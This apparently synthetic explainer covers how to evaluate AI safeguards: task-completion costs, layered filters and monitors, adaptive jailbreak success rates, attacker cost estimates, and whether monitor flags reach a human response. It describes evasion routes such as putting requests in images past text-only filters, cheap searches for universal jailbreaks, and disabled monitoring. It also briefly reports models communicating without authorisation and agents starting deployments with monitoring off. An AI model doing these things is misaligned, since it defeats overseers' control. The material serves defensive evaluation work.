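The researchers then changed only that setting. With the original, faulty setting, a twin for one of the three attacks started at 91.50% accuracy, and three defences raised it by an average of 1.84 points. With normal training, the twin started at 94.18%, and the same defences lowered it by an average of 0.78 points. It ended up at about 93.4% in both cases, so whether the defences raised or lowered accuracy depended on where the model started. When the researchers applied the faulty setting to an attack that had been trained normally, the defences went from lowering accuracy to raising it.

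This can mislead people because the benchmark's overall rating counts such gains as zero loss of performance. The researchers read 48 papers on defences in full, and two of them relied on these results to claim that their defence did not reduce performance. The same could happen with the coding agent if its instructions are poor and the monitor's error messages happen to help it. The monitor would then appear not to reduce the agent's performance until somebody improved the instructions.

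Xu and colleagues do not subtract the clean twin's accuracy loss from the poisoned model's published loss to estimate how much of that loss comes from removing the backdoor. The two models start at different accuracies, and the data can't show how much of the difference between their losses is due to the removal.

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested five defences that decide whether an agent may use a tool, to measure how much they hinder normal work. The researchers ran 97 normal tasks, such as reading a landlord's notice and updating a rent payment, both with and without each defence.

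They also measured what each defence would let through. For every task, they listed actions that the task didn't require, such as redirecting a different payment to a stranger, and checked whether the defence would allow them. A defence's leakage is the share of these actions it allows, weighted by how much harm each could do. An irreversible payment to a stranger counts 27 times as much as an unnecessary look at the user's own files. Testing the defence directly avoids crediting it with stopping attacks that failed only because the agent ignored them.

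| Defence | Leakage | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Cost in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 0.103 | 87.6% | 87.6% | 0.0 |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 0.301 | 92.4% | 89.0% | 3.4 |
| Permission Assistant | 0.081 | 85.6% | 74.2% | 11.3 |
| CaMeL | 0.090 | 86.6% | 64.9% | 21.6 |
| AC4A | 0.111 | 85.6% | 50.5% | 35.1 |

Progent and AC4A have nearly the same leakage, but agents completed 37 percentage points more tasks with Progent. Two of those points were already present in the runs without a defence, so AC4A reduced task completion by 35 points more than Progent did. That difference is far too large to be chance, but the leakage figures are less certain. Three runs of AC4A on identical inputs gave values from 0.096 to 0.136, so the test can't show which defence leaks less.

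A buyer who looked only at leakage would have no reason to prefer either, while one who looked only at completed tasks might choose auto mode, which did well on that measure but had by far the highest leakage. Its leakage figure covers only actions that Claude Code's agent attempted, because the researchers could not query the auto mode monitor separately.

Measuring how much a safeguard reduces task completion requires running the tasks to the end, because counting refusals is unreliable. One wrong refusal can make a whole task fail. If a safeguard wrongly refuses 5% of necessary steps, independently of one another, an agent that needs ten steps will finish only about 60% of its tasks. But agents sometimes find another way to complete a task. Progent refused at least one step of the benchmark's own solution in 22 of 92 tasks, yet the agent completed as many tasks with it as without it.

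### Which part of the system stopped the attack

When an attack fails against a guarded model, the guardrail may have blocked it or the model may have refused on its own. Zhang and colleagues counted these cases separately. Their guardrail was a filter that read each request before the model did and answered blocked requests with a fixed message, so any other refusal must have come from the model. They tested one filter with two models, using 100 harmful requests at a time.

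| What the guardrail could read | Requests it blocked | Requests the model refused | Guardrail's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text, with the request inside an image | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The filter reads only text, so it couldn't check a request contained in an image. It didn't block harmless images either, which confirms that it wasn't processing images at all, rather than misclassifying them. In real use, an attacker can avoid the filter by putting a request in an image.

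The 99% can only happen in a test, because a real filter never receives the plain version of a request that an attacker has disguised. Some test software stores both versions together, so an evaluator can give the filter the wrong one without noticing. The filter appeared to cut attack success by 38 to 59 percentage points when it received the plain version, but by 9 to 20 points when it received the version the attacker sent. In a paired test, the safeguard must therefore receive only the information it will have in use.

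Even a correct count of blocked attacks doesn't measure the safeguard's benefit. In another test by Zhang and colleagues, a different filter blocked 81 of 100 plainly worded requests sent to each of two models. The first model answered five harmful requests both with and without the filter, because it would have refused nearly all of the blocked requests anyway. The second answered 45 without the filter and nine with it. If the company replaces its model, it has to measure the filter's benefit again.

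### Layers that back each other up

The model's own refusals and the filter are separate layers of protection. When layers overlap, the benefit of each depends on which others are switched on. Suppose the company has a monitor and a filter, and 100 attacks would all succeed against the unprotected agent. The monitor stops 90 of them, and the filter stops the same 90. Ten attacks get through whether the company keeps both safeguards or removes either one. If it removes both, all 100 get through.

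An ablation that restores each layer before removing the next would measure a benefit of zero for both the filter and the monitor. A team that deleted both on that basis would let 90 more attacks through, because each zero is correct only for removing one layer while the other stays in place. If the team deleted only the filter and tested again, it would measure a benefit of 90 for the monitor. Testing again helps only if the attacks are strong enough to need the remaining layer.

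Now suppose the layers fail independently, so that each stops 90% of whatever reaches it. Out of 100 attacks, all get through with no layers, 10 with one layer, and 1 with both. Removing either layer lets nine more attacks through, so adding the two ablation results gives a combined benefit of 18 attacks stopped, although the layers together stop 99.

An ablation can also overstate the benefit of safeguards that depend on each other. An alarm that only detects attacks and a switch that cuts the agent off only when the alarm sounds can't stop any attacks alone. If they stop 90 attacks together, removing either one lets all 90 through, so adding the two results gives a combined benefit of 180.

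| Two layers | Attacks through with neither | With one | With both | Extra attacks if one is removed | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop the same 90 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 45 |
| Independent | 100 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 49.5 |
| Useful only together | 100 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 45 |

In practice, layers are rarely independent, because people often build them from similar models and data, so they miss the same attacks. When Cunningham and colleagues compared detectors on attacks from their red teams, the scores of two separate classifiers agreed more with each other than with the scores of a detector inside the main model. Combining that detector with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

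Ablation is especially likely to understate the benefit of backups because it tests them while everything else works. Suppose the monitor and filter stop the same 90 attacks in every 100, but an unnoticed fault disables the monitor 10% of the time. During those periods, the filter stops 90 attacks in 100 that would otherwise succeed, so on average it prevents nine in every 100. A test with a working monitor would still put the filter's benefit at zero. To measure what the filter can do, testers have to attack the system with the monitor switched off.

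Testing every combination of layers would reveal all of these relationships. With n layers there are 2ⁿ combinations, so five layers need 32 tests and ten need 1,024, each covering normal tasks as well as attacks. Removing one layer at a time takes only six tests for five layers, including one of the full system. A team that can't test every combination can still test each layer alone, and test the system without each pair of layers it suspects do the same job.

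If the team wants a single number for each layer, it can calculate the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. The team imagines adding the layers one by one in every possible order, notes how many extra attacks each layer stops when it joins, and takes the average. If v is the number of attacks that a set of layers stops, the value of layer A in a system of two is

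½ × v(A) + ½ × (v(A and B) − v(B))

For the layers that stop the same 90 attacks, this is half of 90 plus half of 0, or 45 each. For independent layers, it is half of 90 plus half of 9, or 49.5 each. The values always add up to the number of attacks the whole system stops, but one-at-a-time ablation results generally do not.

Averaging over orders matters because a layer's apparent benefit depends on when the tester adds it. Sharma and colleagues first tested the red team's prompts on a model with no safety training, and 16% of attacks succeeded. Safety training lowered this to 14%, adding the classifier that reads requests lowered it to 2%, and adding the classifier that reads answers lowered it to 0.5%. In this order, the last classifier accounts for only 1.5 percentage points of the reduction. If the researchers had added it first, it might have accounted for most of the 12 points attributed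 here to the request classifier. Calculating Shapley values for these three layers requires results for all eight combinations, and this sequence covers four.

A Shapley value can help divide credit or a budget, but it's a poor guide to which layer to remove. In the table above, each layer has a value of 45 both when the layers duplicate each other and when neither works without the other. In the first case, the company could remove one layer without letting any more attacks through, as long as the other kept working. In the second, removing one would let 90 more through.

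## Measuring a safeguard by the effort needed to defeat it

In the company's paired test, 12 of 100 staged attacks succeeded with the monitor on. The testers had written all 100 before the test began, so the 12% applies to attackers who do not react when the monitor blocks them. Real attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 12% chance of success, an attacker who can make ten attempts without being cut off has a 72% chance of getting through at least once. Attackers who learn from each failure will usually do better.

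### Attacks that adjust to the defence

A fixed set of old attacks also overstates a defence's strength because the developers have often seen the attacks. Public collections contain prompts that worked on earlier models, and developers use such prompts when they design or train a defence. A high score may then mean only that the defence blocks those prompts. In an adaptive test, the tester knows how the defence works, watches how it responds, and changes the attack accordingly.

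Researchers learned this lesson before chatbots, from the many defences meant to stop people from fooling image classifiers with slightly altered pictures. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers, including Athalye and colleagues in 2018 and Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, regularly used variants of simple, known attacks to break defences that leading conferences had published.

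Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness in 12 recent defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work on each defence and tuned it. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

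One of these defences, MetaSecAlign, trains a model to ignore planted instructions. Its developers reported that 2% of attacks in a standard fixed set succeeded, but 96% of adaptive attacks succeeded in the same test environment. Another, MELON, relies partly on information that the attacker is not supposed to have. An automated search given no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one given full details of its design succeeded 95% of the time, so knowing the design added only 19 percentage points.

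People did even better than the automated search. On a selection of defences and scenarios, the search succeeded in 69% of cases, while entrants in a competition with over 500 participants succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the people, because a case counted as a success for them if any one entrant succeeded.

Fixed test sets are still useful for checking that known attacks stay blocked. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model resists those attacks better, but the figures don't measure how long a person who had studied its defences would need to get past them.

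Nasr and colleagues don't answer that question either, because they didn't try to measure how hard each defence was to break. They wanted to know whether it could be broken, so they gave their attacks generous computing budgets. They accept that a filter that fails their test may still stop unsophisticated attackers, but someone deciding whether to pay for the filter needs to know how sophisticated an attacker must be to defeat it.

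### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute's testers have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Every system would therefore fail a pass-or-fail test, but the time the testers needed varies much more. They tried to get two models released six months apart to answer requests about biological misuse. For the first model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. For the second, experts had to develop a new attack and needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

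A safeguard that eventually fails can still be worth having, because the delay makes some attackers give up. The UK AI Security Institute also describes a benefit to society as a whole, an "adaptation buffer" between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when malicious users can get it cheaply. Defenders can use that time to prepare.

The 40-fold figure comes from one pair of models and one of the most heavily defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the Institute, gives attack times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. In the Institute's data, models' general capability accounts for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. The Institute attributes most of the difference to how much developers invest in defences.

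The Institute's 2026 figures mainly concern hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026) reports that the Institute's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the Institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (the company's published account of the model's tests), reports that the Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

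These figures do not show that progress has stopped. The six hours for hacking can't be compared directly with the seven hours for biology, because developers have put more work into safeguards against biological misuse, and hacking requests are harder to tell apart from legitimate security work.

### Dollars of attacker cost

One expert may achieve far more in an hour than another. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, measures effort in money instead of time. The researchers assembled 1,500 attacks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources, and ran them on four leading models. They then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one attack that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a given subject.

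The estimate has five components: the price of one attempt, how often attacks succeed, how much the successful attacks differ from one another, how many attempts are needed to confirm that an attack is reliable, and how efficiently the attacker spends. The differences between successful attacks matter because an attacker is less likely to find one of ten variants of the same idea by chance than one of ten separate ideas.

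The last two have a large effect. An attacker needs 103 attempts to be confident that an attack meets the 75% standard. A thrifty attacker makes eight attempts first and continues only if at least half succeed. If a share k of the candidate attacks passes this screen, the average number of attempts per candidate is

8 + k × 95

Suppose an attempt costs two cents, one candidate in ten passes the screen, and one in a hundred is a universal jailbreak. The thrifty attacker makes 17.5 attempts per candidate and tries 100 candidates on average, for a total of $35. Without the screen, the same search would cost $206.

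Timm and colleagues call a safeguard weak if the cost is below $500, moderate from $500 to $5,000, and strong above that. They estimated these costs in July 2026:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
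| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

In those cases no attack met the standard, so the researchers had no price to measure. They used the rule of three to calculate $14,200 as the least an attacker would probably have to spend if a universal jailbreak exists. A longer search that also found nothing would have produced a higher figure for the same safeguard.

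The ratings also depend on what the attacker is assumed to do. If the attacker skips the eight-attempt screen, all four of Grok's weak ratings become moderate. The cost of defeating Gemini's safeguards against hacking rises from $581 to about $6,200, which moves its rating from moderate to strong, although the safeguards are the same.

A skilled attacker would probably pay much less than the listed price, which assumes a random search. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok in at least one subject, compared with 385 of 500 combinations chosen by an experienced red-teamer. The automatic grader also missed about 24% of the real successes in a sample that people checked, so even a random search may cost less than the table shows.

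The price per attempt includes what the developer charges for using the model. If a developer halved its prices, the estimated cost of an attack would also halve, and the safeguard would look weaker even though it had not changed.

A low figure is good evidence that a safeguard is weak, but a high one is much less informative because the leaderboard uses only fixed attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 attacks, yet the Institute's adaptive testers had broken the GPT-5.6 safeguards against hacking in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI fixed the attacks they reported, but according to Penligent, the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

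### From added hours to prevented harm

How much harm a delay prevents depends on how long attackers will keep trying. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) connects the two with an "uplift model", where uplift is the harm an AI system adds to what would happen without it. The model covers novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

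Experts first estimate the number of attempts a year, a, and the damage from each success, D. They also estimate f(t), which describes how attackers vary in the time t they are willing to spend, and p(t), the chance that someone who spends that long succeeds. The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. The developer calculates R three times and changes only p(t).

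The first calculation uses the chance of success without the AI system. The second uses the chance of success with an unprotected version that answers every request. The developer estimates this second chance from tests of the model's dangerous capabilities.

The third adds the delay from the safeguards. Suppose an attacker needs answers to r requests and can make Q requests an hour. With the unprotected system this takes r ÷ Q hours. With safeguards it takes r ÷ Q + E(r) hours, where E(r) is the time that a red team needed to get r requests past them. The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later:

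p(r ÷ Q + E(r)) with safeguards = p(r ÷ Q) without them

Finally, the developer subtracts the first risk from the third to find the uplift that remains with the safeguards in place. The safeguards' benefit is the second risk minus the third.

Suppose the company sells its coding agent to the public, and 100 people a year try to use it for the same kind of fraud. Each success costs the victims $100,000. The fraud takes 400 hours without AI and 15 hours with the unprotected agent. Fifty of the attackers give up after 20 hours, 30 after 100 hours, and 20 after 500 hours. For simplicity, assume that everyone who doesn't give up before the fraud is complete succeeds.

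| Situation | Hours needed | Successful frauds | Yearly damage | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 400 | 20 | $2 million | None |
| Unprotected agent | 15 | 100 | $10 million | $8 million |
| Safeguards add 10 minutes | 15.2 | 100 | $10 million | $8 million |
| Safeguards add 7 hours | 22 | 50 | $5 million | $3 million |
| Safeguards add 60 hours | 75 | 50 | $5 million | $3 million |
| Safeguards add 100 hours | 115 | 20 | $2 million | None |

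In this example, raising the delay from ten minutes to seven hours prevents $5 million of damage a year because the first 50 attackers give up. Raising it from seven hours to 60 prevents no further damage, since nobody gives up between 22 and 75 hours. If the first group had been willing to spend 25 hours, the earlier 40-fold increase would have prevented no damage either. The same increase in testers' hours can therefore prevent different amounts of harm, depending on when attackers give up.

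Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false, such as that the number of attempts is fixed and that attackers make the same requests with or without safeguards. A developer can choose cautious values to compensate, but if every value is cautious, the model may produce false alarms and impose needless burdens.

The baseline should also account for what attackers could do with rival products. If a rival sells an agent that can do the fraud in 16 hours, all 100 attackers can use that one, and the company's safeguards prevent no damage however long they take to defeat. Attackers have reason to switch, since *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost of breaking the four models varied by more than a hundredfold. It concludes that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. The company's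 safeguards would still keep its own product out of the fraud, which may matter to its lawyers and customers.

### Why the tests have to be repeated

The AI Security Institute recommends that developers evaluate safeguards against misuse in five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and what the developer is assuming.
2. Describe the planned safeguards, including those that block harmful answers, those that keep attackers from getting access, and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time.
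3. Collect evidence that they work, for example from red teams, fixed sets of attacks and automated attacks, and have outsiders gather or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient, and write down why.

The fourth step is needed because a safeguard can weaken even if its code doesn't change. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that after release, new methods of evasion appear and more people try them. A universal jailbreak also only has to be discovered once. If someone posts the seven-hour jailbreak from the example online, the next attacker needs barely more than the original 15 hours, and the 50 people who had given up can succeed again.

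Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working after release, search the internet for new jailbreaks, and buy them on black markets as an attacker would. If the estimated risk is about to exceed the developer's limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation with example values, risk took three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a one-month response was fast enough. That would be too slow for harm that an attacker can cause in a few days, a problem that Clymer and colleagues leave open.

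Some developers already test continuously. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 system card that it used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and that testing continues while the model is in use.

### Paid testers and real attackers

The weakest part of the uplift model is the assumption that the red team's hours resemble those of real attackers. To try to keep the estimate cautious, Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more skilled than the novice attackers, have at least the same information and resources, are paid a lot for success, and own no shares in the developer. They also say the developer shouldn't train the safeguards on the testers' attacks, except through the routine patches it would make anyway.

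Account bans need a separate test, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. The main red team keeps its accounts, but the developer adds hours to the team's total for every ban it would have received. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account. Neither team can break the law, so experts estimate how much time a criminal could save with, for example, a stolen identity.

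A skilled tester should be faster than a novice working alone, and the UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop the attack its experts found. But novices can get training. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. To check whether testers' hours reflect the effort real attackers need, a developer would also have to know how long successful attackers took and how many others gave up, and neither group has much reason to disclose this.

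Automation makes hours of human testing an even less reliable forecast of the effort a future attack will take. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced a fully automated method for developing universal jailbreaks, and reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which human testers had fully defeated only once in more than 3,700 hours. Those hours accurately measured how hard it was for people to break the system with the methods they had, but could not be used to predict the effort required by a method nobody had tried.

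Once an attack is automated, most of its cost is computing. If the price of an attempt fell to a tenth of its current level, the leaderboard's lower limit of $14,200 would become $1,420, and a safeguard at that limit would drop from strong to moderate.

The company can allow for this by repeating its calculation with every delay cut to a tenth. The seven-hour safeguard would then add 42 minutes, and all 100 frauds would succeed. The 60-hour safeguard would add six hours, which is still enough to make the first 50 attackers give up. Its extra 53 hours, which prevented no damage in the original calculation, would now prevent $5 million of damage a year.

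## Testing alarms that almost never go off

Delaying attackers is useful only if the safeguard is running when they arrive and somebody acts on its alarm. An empty log doesn't show whether either condition holds, so somebody has to test both by setting off the alarm on purpose.

### Parts that fail without anyone noticing

Maintenance engineers say that a part such as a fire detector has a hidden function, meaning a job whose failure goes unnoticed in normal operation. The idea is part of reliability-centred maintenance, a method for deciding what upkeep each part of a machine needs. F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines introduced the formal method to commercial aviation in 1978, according to Efficient Plant's *Understanding Hidden Failures in RCM Analyses* (2003). Efficient Plant's *Failure Finding* estimates that up to 40% of the ways a complex industrial system can fail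 are hidden.

The remedy is to look for the fault at regular intervals, which the US nuclear industry calls a surveillance test, as Nuclear Engineering International notes. How much this helps depends on how often the part fails and how often someone tests it. Suppose a part fails at random λ times a year, and someone tests it every T years and immediately repairs any fault. At a time t after a test, the chance that the part has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt as long as λt is small. The chance is zero just after a test and about λT just before the next one, so on average it is half of that:

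share of time dead ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

A part that fails once in ten years on average, with a test every year, is dead about 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2, or 5%, of the time. If nobody ever tests it, the chance that it is dead after ten years is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. The exact averages for this part are slightly lower than the shortcut gives, and the gap widens as the tests get rarer:

| Time between tests | Average share of time dead | Chance that it is dead just before the test |
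|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| One year | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| Five years | 21% | 39% |
| Ten years | 37% | 63% |

Dead time lowers s, the share of attempts that the monitor stops. If the company's monitor fails as often as this part and stops 80% of attempts when it is working, s is 0.76 with yearly tests. Without tests, s falls to 0.29 by the tenth year.

The same reasoning gives a sensible interval. If each test costs K and a working monitor is worth b a year in prevented losses, a year's tests cost K ÷ T and the dead time costs about b × λ × T ÷ 2. The total is lowest when

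T = √(2 × K ÷ (λ × b))

At the break-even rate of demands, the company's monitor prevents $70,000 of expected losses a year. If a test costs $500, the company should run one about every four and a half months. This interval is a rough guide, because software doesn't wear out at a steady rate. It usually breaks when somebody changes something, so the company should also test the monitor after every update to the agent, the monitor or the systems that carry its alarms.

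A test has to cover the whole chain from the danger to the response. *Failure Finding* recommends checking a fire alarm by blowing smoke at the detector and listening for the bell, and checking a low-pressure switch by lowering the oil pressure. Pressing a test button on the bell would leave the detector and the wiring untested. If a yearly test can reveal only 80% of the possible faults, the rest accumulate, and after ten years the chance that the alarm won't work is about 21%, compared with 5% if the test could reveal them all.

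Anthropic had a failure of this kind with the classifiers that are supposed to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers had no record that could have shown them the gap. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms during that time.

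Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and another 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, so the failure probably did little harm. But the red-teamers had sent hundreds of dangerous-looking requests through the platform without exposing the fault, presumably because they were studying the models' answers. A single forbidden request, sent to check that the classifier blocked it, would have revealed the problem on the first day.

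### Fake guns in X-ray pictures

Airport security has the same difficulty with human screeners. A screener may look at bags for years without seeing a bomb, so an employer can't measure how many bombs the screener would find. The US Federal Aviation Administration decided to test screeners with planted incidents, which are harmless imitations of real threats. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the system, Threat Image Projection, when it was about to reach American checkpoints. The software randomly inserts a picture of a gun or other threat into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reacts.

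The pictures also give screeners practice they need, because people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched mock X-ray images of baggage for targets. When targets were rarer, the volunteers spent less time looking and missed a larger share of them. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

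Real threats are much rarer than that. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some misses in the laboratory are hasty answers that people correct if they are allowed to, but a screener who has already sent the bag through may not be able to.

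Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to improve the search for rare targets, including working in pairs and forcing people to slow down. The only one that worked was inserting short periods in which targets were frequent and searchers learned whether they had been right. These periods also led searchers to raise more false alarms.

These findings mean that a human reviewer will probably do better in a test where half the cases are attacks than in ordinary work, where almost none are. Planting test incidents in ordinary work avoids this problem. A screener who sees a fake gun in one bag out of every hundred gets used to finding guns, and that habit should carry over to real guns that look similar. But if the employer stops showing the fake images, the detection rate measured with them no longer applies.

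American airports sometimes stopped showing screeners the fake images for long periods. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the image software did not work with some new X-ray machines, so officials had turned it off on those machines. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had no process for checking whether every airport was sending in results, and almost 14% of airports reported none in 2013. The test of the screeners was itself a hidden function, because headquarters had no routine way to notice when it stopped.

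### Sending people through the checkpoint

Fake images test only the person watching the screen. They don't test whether staff would find a bomb under someone's clothes, or whether a colleague would properly search a bag after the screener spots a gun in it. Covert tests cover both, because the tester carries a real or imitation weapon through the checkpoint.

The best-known American tests took place in 2015. In *TSA*, Roth (2015) described them to Congress as inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the TSA. His auditors, with no special knowledge or training, tried to carry weapons through checkpoints at eight airports. They found failures of equipment, procedures and people, and "layers of security simply missing", with consistent results at every airport. The exact figures are classified, but the Washington Free Beacon's *Problems Persist in TSA Efforts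 to Protect Air Passengers* reports that screeners missed the weapons in more than 95% of cases.

The TSA had run its own covert tests for years, and in 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports. GAO reports that screeners did worse against the contractor's testers than they had against local ones. TSA officials concluded that the earlier pass rates had probably been too high, and suspected that screeners had known when they were being tested. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise, and one small airport relied on new employees and staff borrowed from other agencies. The gap between the local and outside results shrank over the next six months, after headquarters began discussing the contractor's findings with the airports.

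A covert test can also become too easy even when nobody recognises the tester, because screeners learn the methods. TSA's *Covert Testing* explains that once screeners consistently find the test items, the testers start again with harder ones. A rising pass rate could therefore mean that screeners have become better at finding threats, or only that they have learned the current test methods.

### From a flag to a response

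AI companies face a similar problem with offline monitoring, in which a model reads the transcripts of agents' work after the agents have finished. GovAI found that OpenAI and Anthropic test this monitoring with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that imitate what a misaligned agent might do. The testers feed these to the monitor and count how many it flags.

A flag doesn't stop anything. The monitor has to cover the session in the first place, and after it flags an attack, the case has to get through any later filters, a person has to recognise it as serious, and someone has to act in time. Suppose the company sets up offline monitoring for its coding agents, with these invented rates:

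| Stage | Share that gets through | Attacks left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor covers the session | 90% | 900 |
| The monitor flags the attack | 95% | 855 |
| The flag survives automatic filtering and reaches a person | 60% | 513 |
| The person recognises the attack and escalates it | 80% | 410 |
| Someone stops the agent before it does the damage | 70% | 287 |

The company could truthfully announce that its monitor flags 95% of attacks, although the company responds in time to only 29%. Improving the monitor until it flags 99% would raise the response rate to 30%, while improving the filter until it passes on 90% of true flags would raise it to 43%. A team that measures only the monitor would not learn that improving the filter would help more. Multiplying the rates gives the right result only if each rate describes the attacks that reached that stage. For example, if the 80%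 for human reviewers comes from a test with obvious attacks, the final figure is too high.

When attacks are rare, most of any detector's flags are false alarms, so companies filter them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Anthropic's disclosures that monitors on the company's most-used internal platform flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flags, and people review about 50 of the transcripts, or one in 2,000. Outsiders can't check whether the filter discards only false alarms. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks reach a person.

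Monitoring can also miss activity because it is turned off. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have started deployments with monitoring disabled, and that Anthropic acknowledges there are simple ways to turn off its own monitoring. A test that feeds transcripts directly to the monitor would miss these gaps because it doesn't check whether monitoring is on in deployment.

Little evidence exists about how well people review alarms. Anthropic states that it has not extensively evaluated its summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Reviewers can miss a problem, or notice it and not pass it on. According to an OpenAI report cited in a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, a team at the company had noticed by late May 2026 that models were communicating without authorisation, but nobody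 escalated this as significant.

Delays can make even a monitor that catches everything ineffective. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before staff stopped it.

A test that measured only the time until the flag would have recorded a delay of 15 minutes. A surge of flags could make the wait for review much longer. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people continued to review 50 a week, the backlog would take years to clear, although a company would presumably review faster in an emergency.

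GovAI recommends that companies publish figures for each of these stages: the share of their models' outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. It also asks companies to make the synthetic attacks resemble plausible real ones, since the figures mean little otherwise.

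### Running a drill

A company can also test its monitoring and human review together. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the agents' activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Some flaws would land in unmonitored sessions, so gaps in coverage would count as misses. US regulators already require clinical laboratories to take a similar test, in which they process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that published the proposal, has planted failures in real agent transcripts to test monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. No company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

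Even a few drills can be useful. If the company believes that it responds to 95% of attacks and the true figure is 29%, ten independent drills will almost certainly reveal the difference, because it should expect to respond to about three of the planted attacks instead of nine or ten. Measuring the rate precisely takes more drills. If the company responds to 14 of 50 planted attacks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 42%. The result for the whole chain doesn't show which stage failed, so the company should record how far each planted attack got.

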